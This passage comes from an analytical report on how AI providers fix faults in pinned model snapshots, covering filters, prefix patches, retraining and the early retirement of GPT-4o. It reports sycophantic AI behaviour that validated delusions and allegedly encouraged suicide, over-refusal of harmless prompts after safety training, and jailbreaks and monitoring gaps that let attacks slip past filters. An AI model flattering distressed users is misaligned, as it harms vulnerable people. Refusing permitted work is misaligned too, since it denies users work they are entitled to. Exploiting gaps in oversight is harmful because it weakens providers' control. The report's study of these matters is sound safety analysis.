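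Gradual flattery is much harder for a filter to catch. Suppose a model spends several weeks encouraging a user's belief that he has made a great scientific discovery. Each reply might be warm and a little too generous, and a person labeling any one of them would probably call it harmless. The harm builds up over many replies, perhaps across separate conversations, and depends on facts about the user that never appear in the text. An exchange classifier has more context than a filter that checks only the answer, but still not enough to detect this kind of harm.

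A wrong drug dose is hard to filter for a different reason. The request is innocent and the answer looks just like a correct one. To catch the error, the filter would need more reliable medical knowledge than the model it checks, and a provider with such a filter might do better to use the filter's model to answer the question.

Blocking is also a poor remedy for faults like these. Refusing to answer a would-be poisoner harms nobody, but a distressed user may well be worse off if the conversation suddenly stops. That user needs a better reply, which a filter cannot write. The provider could send the conversation to another model, but then the customer would no longer be getting the snapshot it pinned.

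How often the fault appears also matters. If a model flatters users in 5% of its answers, an accurate filter has to block 5% of its answers, and few customers would call that product stable. Weapons requests are so rare that a perfect filter would block almost nothing. Real filters make mistakes, though, and when attacks are rare, most of what they block will be harmless. If one request in 100,000 were a genuine attempt to build a weapon and the filter refused 0.05% of traffic, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would fall on innocent people. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that Fable 5 for a time handed users to a weaker model if they asked "What is protein?" Many people would accept that nuisance to prevent mass murder, but far fewer would accept it to prevent flattery.

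Sharma and colleagues designed their rules to be easy to extend, so a provider could write one against encouraging delusions and perhaps catch the most blatant cases. The published tests of both generations concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't measure how well such a rule would work. When Anthropic first deployed the filters in 2025, it did not intend them to address other harms, narrow jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*.

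### Which snapshots get the new filters

The argument for filters depends on providers putting them around old snapshots, but documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that both companies put new filters mainly around their stronger models.

Anthropic introduced its real-time weapons filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under baseline protections because it judged that model well short of the danger threshold. Using the new filters with Sonnet 3.7 was apparently technically feasible, since Anthropic had already run a bug bounty in which they guarded that model.

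Claude Sonnet 4.5 later got its own weapons filters, which blocked harmless requests from some developers. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises these developers to switch to the older Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures", and to consider having their software automatically retry blocked requests on that model.

Anthropic has since made this a general practice. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company builds safeguards "to match the capabilities of a model". Claude Opus 5.5 has stricter biology filters than Opus 5 and adds filters for some work on developing advanced AI. If one of these filters blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 5 answers it by default. API customers have to switch this fallback on. They can also have blocked Fable 5 requests retried on Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's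 *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes.

Anthropic treats an older model as safer for handling a risky request, on the theory that a less capable model can do less damage. The older model, Opus 4.8, also has its own safety systems, which may block the request again.

Several models have cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme that relaxes these filters for approved security professionals. Until October 2026, the scheme covered Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5. All four presumably had the filters, since otherwise there would have been nothing to relax. The list doesn't show whether earlier models had them.

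OpenAI also limits some safety checks to certain models. When it introduced GPT-5, it added classifiers to find and stop hazardous information, which a heading in its *Safety checks* describes as "for GPT-5 and forward". That description excludes the dated GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, which are still in service, though OpenAI may well check them in other ways. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI applies its additional cybersecurity and biology checks only to certain models, and a user who runs into one of these checks may be offered a faster, less capable model instead.

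It is also unclear whether users caught breaking OpenAI's rules can keep using an older snapshot. OpenAI warns that users it confidently identifies as breaking them will lose access to its models, but then says they will get an error on all future GPT-5 requests.

Old snapshots may also be harder to monitor. For the models it calls "covered", Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Customers who qualify for zero data retention can keep using earlier models under their existing agreements, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. A live filter can still check those customers' requests, but a monitor that reviews stored conversations has none to review. If an attacker finds a new jailbreak through such an account, the provider may have no example to start the rapid-response loop with.

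## The case for changing the model itself

A filter can't fix flattery that builds gradually, because there may be no single answer worth blocking. A provider can train the model to give better replies instead.

Jailbreaks are another reason to change the model. A filter leaves the fault in the weights, so an attack that gets past the filter reaches a model that is still vulnerable. If the provider also retrains the model, the attacker has to beat two defenses.

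The second defense may be weak, however. In Anthropic's bug bounty, ordinary safety training barely reduced the success of expert attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, discusses one possible reason, the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some kinds of later training change a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. The evidence comes from selected models and does not show that all safety training works this way. But a provider can't assume that a model has lost the ability to give dangerous instructions because it has stopped giving them.

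### Three ways to change a model

A provider can retrain a snapshot and release the result under a new identifier. The old snapshot keeps working, and customers who pinned it can test the new one and decide when to switch.

It can also retrain the model and release the new weights under the existing name. Everyone gets the fix at once, but customers can't test it beforehand or go back if it breaks something. OpenAI updates models in ChatGPT this way, and sometimes updates API aliases with them. In February 2026, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant under the same name, and developers could reach the updated model through the alias `gpt-5.2-chat-latest`, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

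The remaining option is to freeze the weights and train a small set of added parameters that change the model's behavior. The provider can restore the original model at any time by removing them.

### A patch made of 50 vectors

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) built an add-on of this kind, meant to resemble the small patches that software companies send out between major releases.

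A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The patch is a prefix, *P*, of 50 extra vectors placed before every input. It takes up as much room as 50 tokens of text, but training can give its vectors values that don't match any word. In Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the study, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 204,800 parameters, about 0.003% of the model's 7 billion.

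Training adjusts only these numbers, with the aim of making the old model imitate a safer one. Written as an objective, the ideal prefix is

P* = arg min over P of E[ KL( π_safe(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | [P; x]) ) ]

Here *x* is a prompt, π_safe gives the safer model's probabilities for the next token, and π_old gives the old model's probabilities when the prefix comes before the prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. E is the average over the training prompts.

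Calculating this directly would require the safer model's probabilities, which its owner may not share, so Arif and colleagues approximate it in two stages that need only the safer model's written answers.

The first stage is imitation. The safer model answers each training prompt, and training adjusts the prefix to make the old model more likely to produce the same answer, token by token. If *y*ₜ is token *t* of the safer model's answer, the quantity to minimize is

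L₁(P) = −Σ log π_old(yₜ | [P; x], y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Starting the prefix from the vectors of a short written instruction to be safe gave better results than starting it from random numbers.

The second stage uses direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers. Each pair has a preferred answer from the safer model, *y*₊, and a rejected one from the old model, *y*₋. Training minimizes the average of

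L₂(P) = −log σ(β · r), where r = log[π_P(y₊) / π_old(y₊)] − log[π_P(y₋) / π_old(y₋)]

In this formula, π_P is the old model with the prefix, π_old is the same model without it, and σ is the function used in Anthropic's probe. The loss falls as the prefix makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. The constant β, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly the preferences count. The team discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally toxic or the preferred answer was itself unsafe.

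Both stages were necessary, because imitation alone produced fluent text that was still toxic, and preference training alone reduced toxicity but made the writing worse.

To test the patch, the team sampled five continuations of each of 120 innocuous prompts known to draw toxic text from models. Perplexity measures how poorly a reference model predicts a text. A score of 8 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores usually mean more fluent text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

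| Model | Toxic rate, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% → 18.3% | 8.80 → 10.79 | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.8% → 23.3% | 8.20 → 13.87 | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya 23 8B | 88.3% → 1.7% | 8.92 → 12.99 | 49.4% → 44.0% |

These are large safety gains for a patch that took under two hours to train. But perplexity rose by 23%, 69% and 46% in the three models, so Arif and colleagues are generous in describing fluency as preserved. Each patched model also had higher perplexity than the safer model it was imitating. Aya 23 lost more than five points on the exam, though the two Llama models lost almost nothing.

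The team also trained patches against harmful requests. Three models that had complied with 68% to 70% of 320 such requests complied with none after patching. A model that refused everything would get the same score, and the study reports no test of whether the patched models refuse harmless requests. On this test, each patched model also has the same perplexity, to four decimal places, as the safer model it imitated. That is hard to reconcile with published sample refusals that differ in wording.

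The safer model that supplies the training answers doesn't have to be related to the model being patched. Llama 2 was less toxic after training on answers from Aya 23 or Llama 3 than after training on answers from a detoxified version of itself. A provider with many old snapshots could therefore use its newest model to write training answers for all of them, although each would still need its own patch.

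But a snapshot may need more than one fix over its life, and the patches interfere with each other. In a separate test on Llama 2, with 25 continuations per prompt, the toxicity patch cut the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. When the team trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed old toxicity examples into the new training. After a third round, on refusing harmful requests, it reached 85%. When the team instead froze the earlier patches and added new ones beside them, the toxic rate was 93%. Averaging three separately trained patches removed nearly all of their benefit. A provider that patched a snapshot three times would have to retest the earlier fixes after each new one, and might well find that the first had almost stopped working.

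A provider could install one of these patches on a pinned model and truthfully tell customers that the weights had not changed, but that would not guarantee that the model behaves as before. The model processes the prefix before every request, including an ordinary insurance claim, so the prefix can affect every token of the summary. A filter, by contrast, leaves any summary it lets through exactly as the model wrote it. For the firm with the claims tool, a prefix is therefore closer to a new model than to a new filter, even if it contains very few numbers.

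### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what can go wrong when a provider changes a model under an existing name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, as it had several times before, and the new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI said the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

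The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately.

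OpenAI had also tested the combined update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation results and user feedback than to the expert testers' impressions, and launched the update.

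The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described better memory and problem-solving, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". After watching early use and complaints for two days, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users were to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

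About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of the answers users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, the model said it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. Another user reported that, after an hour's conversation, the model told them they were a divine messenger. These are users' own reports, and nobody has published a count of the people the update harmed.

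Supporters of in-place changes can point out that the episode lasted less than a week. If OpenAI had released the faulty version under a new identifier and waited for people to choose to leave it, some would have stayed much longer, particularly those who enjoyed the flattery. But an in-place change had also delivered the fault to everyone in two days, and users could not go back to an older version until OpenAI restored it.

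The speed of the rollback is also weak evidence that a provider can fix other faults quickly. OpenAI had a better version from the week before and only had to restore it. A jailbreak found in a snapshot that has been in service for a year was probably there from the start, so there may be no clean version to restore, and the provider would then have to train one. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, whom Georgetown Law cites, likewise thought that fully addressing sycophancy would take deeper changes in training rather than a quick fix. Georgetown Law adds that, three months later, OpenAI had published only summaries of its corrections and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

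OpenAI concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Weeks later, in June 2025, it rolled back another update, this time to the small reasoning model o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

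Developers who had pinned a dated GPT-4o snapshot presumably did not receive the April update, since OpenAI describes it as a change to ChatGPT. Those using the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` had less protection, because OpenAI had released its March changes to GPT-4o through that alias immediately and planned to put them in a dated snapshot some weeks later.

### A safety retraining that worked

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, by then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. It again kept the model's name. This update is much closer to what supporters of retraining want.

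OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses for problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. OpenAI then trained the model further and compared it with the August 15 version.

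OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health test (delusions, psychosis and mania) and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance test. A separate estimate from real traffic showed smaller but still large improvements, with unsatisfactory responses falling by about 65% for mental health and 80% for emotional reliance. The model also performed better in long conversations.

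OpenAI wrote the guides, built the tests and used language models to grade most of the answers, so the result needs some outside support. The clinicians provided limited support, finding that the update gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in challenging mental health conversations, although this compared it with a different, older model. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which shows how hard it is to identify the right answer.

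The side effects were small. Of 13 categories of forbidden content, 12 improved and one, extremism, fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. Resistance to known jailbreaks improved in all four categories tested. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. A two-point loss wouldn't bother many people seeking comfort from a chatbot, but a company using the model to look up facts might reasonably object to more wrong answers in exchange for a fix its users may never need. The addendum does not measure whether the update made the model refuse more harmless requests.

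### What safety training does to other tasks

Researchers have found much larger side effects in models with public weights. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a model that had become much less safe when others trained it to reason through problems step by step. They trained two versions of it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The first version learned from a short, fixed line of thought followed by a flat refusal, and the second from long chains of reasoning in SafeChain, an existing safety dataset. They then tested both on mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

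| Version of the model | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. This is probably because they taught it to cut its thinking short on every kind of question. The longer examples did less damage but fixed only about half the problem. After training on the same examples, another model, LIMO-32B, scored eight points lower on the science questions and gave slightly more harmful answers.

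Newer methods have greatly reduced the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, on the theory that a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognize the harm.

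Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, correct each training step directly. Training works by repeatedly nudging the weights, and the gradient gives the direction of the nudge. Let *g*ₛ be the gradient for safety and *g*ᵣ the gradient for reasoning. When the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] gᵣ

For example, a model with two weights might have a safety gradient of (3, −1) and a reasoning gradient of (0, 2), which have opposite signs on the second weight. Their dot product gₛ · gᵣ is −2 and ‖gᵣ‖² is 4, so the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). The safety update still changes the first weight, but it no longer works against reasoning.

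A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged 64.8% on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, down slightly from 65.5%. But its score on LiveCodeBench, one of the two coding tests, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The correction also protects only the abilities represented in the reasoning data, so the insurance firm would still have to run its own tests.

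Refusals of harmless requests remain a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues measured them on three sets of prompts and compared several training methods on the same DeepSeek model. The safety score in the last column is an average over two sets of harmful requests, including jailbreaks.

| Training method | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
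| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |

Every method that made the model reliably safe also made it refuse at least a fifth of these harmless prompts. Training on harmless examples more than halved the refusals but made the model slightly less safe. The encouraging scores for mathematics and coding, however, seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts, because the safety scores published with them match that version's. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a similar pattern when two other training runs raised the same base model's refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%. Both trained versions refused every harmful request that was stated outright, but they were less reliable when they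 had to infer the harmful purpose from scattered fragments.

These figures exaggerate what most customers would notice. The tests deliberately use harmless requests that look harmful. Few insurance claims look harmful, but an app for survivors of sexual violence sends such requests all day. The tested models are also small, and they had very little safety training before the researchers added broad training. A provider fixing one fault in a commercial snapshot starts from a model that already refuses most harmful requests. OpenAI's October update is probably a better guide to the side effects of a careful fix by a large company. The open experiments show how bad the side effects of a careless fix could be, and why *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

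### Customers who stay on the old version

The side effects are a good reason to release a retrained model under a new identifier, so that customers can find out what else has changed before they depend on it. But this leaves anyone still using the old snapshot exposed to the original fault.

This reply is very strong for jailbreaks, because an attacker can request the old snapshot unless the provider also filters it or shuts it down.

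The reply is weaker for faults that harm a customer's own users, because each customer who moves off the snapshot protects its users. Suppose a fault would seriously harm 100 people a month across all the products built on a snapshot. If customers serving 80% of those people move within a month, about 20 people a month remain at risk. The firms with the most vulnerable users also have the strongest reason to move quickly, as long as the provider tells them plainly what is wrong. But 20 people a month is still a lot, and they usually can't tell which snapshot an app is using.

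Retraining under the pinned name would protect those 20 at once. It would also put an untested model into every other product on the snapshot, and the GPT-4o update shows that even a provider with extensive tests can miss a serious new fault. In most cases, it is safer to release the fix under a new identifier with a clear warning. Aliases can switch to it immediately because their users have agreed to that. Some customers will ignore the warning and keep using the old snapshot for as long as it is available.

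## The case for retiring a faulty snapshot early

Retirement protects people who a voluntary fix would miss. Once a provider stops serving a snapshot, attackers can no longer choose it, and an app's users no longer depend on whether the developer read a warning. The provider also doesn't have to understand the fault first, which helps with problems like flattery that filters handle badly and that may take months to train away.

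The argument for retiring a snapshot early is mostly about how customers behave. Some stay on an old model for as long as they can, even if it costs them more. In late 2025, some applications still ran on GPT-4o, although VentureBeat listed its API price as twice that of the newer GPT-5.1 for input and the same for output. When a model's fault is that it pleases people too much, the customers who refuse to leave may well be the ones it harms.

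### GPT-4o's removal, return and withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Many users were upset, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. According to VentureBeat, it also promised substantial notice before any future removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice.

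The API had a different schedule, because OpenAI had sold several models under the GPT-4o name:

| Version | What it is | Date of notice | Last day or shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | The chatbot's model, updated over time | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` | API alias for the ChatGPT version | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
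| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Pinned snapshot | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Pinned snapshots | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

The model in ChatGPT changed several times, and `chatgpt-4o-latest` changed with it. The dated snapshots kept their 2024 weights, and developers can still use the last two.

### The version in the lawsuits

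Ten days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a California judge ordered twelve lawsuits against the company to proceed together (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December 1, 2026, the number had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and delusions, and in one case a killing. In Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, their lawyers say the coordinated cases arise from OpenAI's "GPT-4o product."

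The lawyers' statement to the court that the first group of cases all involved the same product "(and even version)" is only loosely true. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a Californian with bipolar disorder, defines the product as ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model and blames updates that OpenAI made in November 2024, January 2025 and the following months. The two snapshots still in the API can't contain any of the 2025 changes, although the one from November 2024 may be close to what ChatGPT users had that winter.

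The complaint also blames parts of ChatGPT outside the model's weights, including the memory feature, which stored details from Lines's conversations and used them in later ones. Developers who call a 2024 snapshot through the API have to build any such feature themselves. The lawsuits are therefore evidence about a consumer product, and only indirectly about the remaining snapshots. However, a companion app running on one of those snapshots could recreate much of that product.

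The sycophantic update of April 2025 lasted less than a week and can't account for these cases. Lines told the model that he believed he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that this was a delusion, it replied that doubt was part of the journey. The complaint quotes messages leading up to his suicide attempt from March 28, 2025, almost four weeks before the update. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima republished, also reported that the model was still sycophantic after OpenAI restored the March version.

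Austin Gordon's death is the most direct argument against restoring a retired model. Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and disliked GPT-5, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026). He greeted the restored model with relief on August 12, 2025. His mother's lawsuit alleges that it went on to romanticize death in conversations that continued until October 28. He died by suicide within days of the last one. If her account is right, the restoration left Gordon exposed to a harmful model for eleven more weeks.

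No court has tested that account, and nobody can know whether Gordon would have lived without GPT-4o. OpenAI called his death a tragedy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The company has denied that ChatGPT caused the death of another user, 16-year-old Adam Raine. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

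Counting cases doesn't settle how dangerous GPT-4o was. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it might account for most of the cases even if its competitors were just as dangerous.

Retiring a faulty snapshot protects people only if the replacement lacks the fault. In August 2025 that was doubtful, because OpenAI had not yet retrained GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. By February 2026, OpenAI presumably had a much better replacement, so the second withdrawal was easier to defend on safety grounds than the first.

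Some of the plaintiffs' complaints support keeping models stable. Gordon's mother objects that OpenAI did not tell users what it had changed in GPT-4o, or when. Allan Brooks, a plaintiff from Ontario, says that ChatGPT was a useful resource for more than two years and then changed without warning, Fortune (2025) reported. A pinned model would at least have spared them unannounced changes to its weights.

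### Two explanations for the withdrawal

OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT because newer models now offered more of the warmth and creativity that users had missed, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also withdrew it because officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models.

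These accounts are compatible, since the sources described safety as only part of the reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already acknowledged in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users. But OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day, which looks more like a routine retirement. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI probably wouldn't have made that exception if it had considered the model an urgent danger.

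The explanation for the retirement matters to developers. If it had cited safety instead of low usage, anyone running a companion app on a 2024 snapshot would have had a reason to check that snapshot for the same fault.

The 0.1% is also a larger group than it sounds. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Dupré, in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, applied it to 800 million weekly users, which gives 800,000. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

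The safety risk depended on who GPT-4o's remaining users were. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, a figure that Tech Justice Law cites in the Lines complaint. At that rate, between 150 and 1,200 of GPT-4o's remaining users would have had such conversations in a week. The number could have been considerably higher if distressed people were more likely to become attached to the model. This estimate doesn't show that GPT-4o made any of them worse.

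An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the fault, VentureBeat reported. Roon argued that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The argument goes too far, because customers also defend models that work well for them. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. That is a large share, but many of the other posters may have had ordinary reasons, such as a preference for the model's creative writing.

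Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users tried to get around the withdrawal by building their own versions of GPT-4o through the API, with the original model's help. After February 17, the API offered only the 2024 snapshots for text conversations, so these users could no longer call the exact model they had been talking to. They also lost whatever protections OpenAI had added to ChatGPT for people in distress. Nobody has published a count of these users, and the technical work probably deterred most people. But those who did it were likely among the most attached, and retiring the model only in ChatGPT had moved them somewhere with less supervision.

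### Three months' notice instead of six

When OpenAI set a retirement date for the last two GPT-4o snapshots in October 2026, it gave half its published minimum notice for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI didn't invoke that exception in its announcement. The same date and notice period apply to GPT-4.1 and to the small versions of both models, which would be odd if the reason was a fault in GPT-4o.

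The snapshots also don't look like specialized variants, for which three months' notice is enough. OpenAI's examples are versions for chat, coding and research, and it had given six months' notice for the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. A general change of policy doesn't fit either, since OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5.1 on October 1, less than two weeks earlier.

The remaining explanations are a commercial decision, a mistake or an undisclosed safety concern, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows which is correct. On October 30, a developer complained in its developer community that the shutdown came "without required notice". By mid-November the thread had no replies. If OpenAI can halve its notice without giving a reason, customers cannot tell whether an early retirement was for safety or routine.

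A shutdown may not end all access to a model. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. A provider that retires a snapshot because it is dangerous would have to refuse such requests, or customers who could pay for dedicated capacity would still be able to use the faulty model.

### Withdrawing a model from the public but not from developers

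Google had already tried a partial withdrawal with Gemma, a family of small models whose weights anyone can download. In the fall of 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of rape when asked about her. Around the start of November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it in the API. Google said that Gemma was a tool for developers and that it had never intended the public to ask the model factual questions.

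The removal kept Gemma away from some of the people least likely to know its limits, but it didn't make the model more accurate. An app built on the API could still defame the same person with the same false accusation. Google also couldn't have retired Gemma completely, because other people already had copies of the weights.

The same division makes more sense for GPT-4o. The plaintiffs describe harm from long, personal conversations, which don't occur in a tool that summarizes insurance claims. Withdrawing the model from ChatGPT ended access for most of the people at risk without breaking the insurance firm's product. But it did not do so for users of companion apps, and a similar withdrawal would be nearly useless against a jailbreak.

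### What retirement costs customers and users

Full retirement forces every customer to move, including those the fault never affected. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), explained that even a much better model will do worse than the old one at some tasks, especially if developers have tuned their prompts to the old model's quirks. He added that OpenAI generally preferred not to make developers switch every few months. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down more than two dozen models and variants.

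Early retirement makes it harder to move to a new model because it leaves less time. Suppose the insurance firm needs eight weeks to choose a new model, repeat its tests on 2,000 old claims and rewrite its prompt. This is annoying but manageable with six months' notice. If the firm gets only two weeks, it has to switch off the tool for six weeks or use a model it hasn't finished checking, which might cause its customers more errors than the fault would have.

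Customers also lose any fine-tuning, the further training they did on their own examples, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the underlying model. Versions built on the last GPT-4o snapshots will stop working on January 14, 2027. OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning for its remaining users on January 6, so customers who want to train a replacement that way must start before then.

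People attached to GPT-4o felt its loss personally. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, most of them to keep the model. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought some users might grieve as they would for a friend. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who used GPT-4o herself, feared that its removal could lead to suicides.

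Like the plaintiffs' accounts, these are individual stories, and they can't establish whether GPT-4o helped more people than it harmed. They do suggest that a sudden retirement can be dangerous when the fault is emotional dependence. Willison made a similar point about the August 2025 removal, writing that someone who relies on a model for life advice may suffer if it disappears without warning. A provider can close a weapons jailbreak overnight because users don't need time to adjust to losing it. With a model like GPT-4o, the provider has to weigh the harm of each extra week against the harm of removing the model suddenly, and a few weeks' notice with clear directions to human help may be safer.

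People also get attached to models with no known fault. In the summer of 2025, admirers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet held a mock funeral for it in San Francisco. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* took the event as a preview of what AI companies should now expect.

Researchers lose access too, and they have particular reasons to study a model that went wrong. Once the last GPT-4o snapshots are gone, outsiders can't run new tests of how the model responds to delusional users or find out which fixes would have helped. Saved answers are a poor substitute, though in October 2026 one member of OpenAI's developer forum asked others for archived outputs from a retired GPT-3.5 snapshot. A provider could avoid most of this loss by keeping the weights and letting approved researchers run them after public access ends.

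### Anthropic's commitments to its retired models

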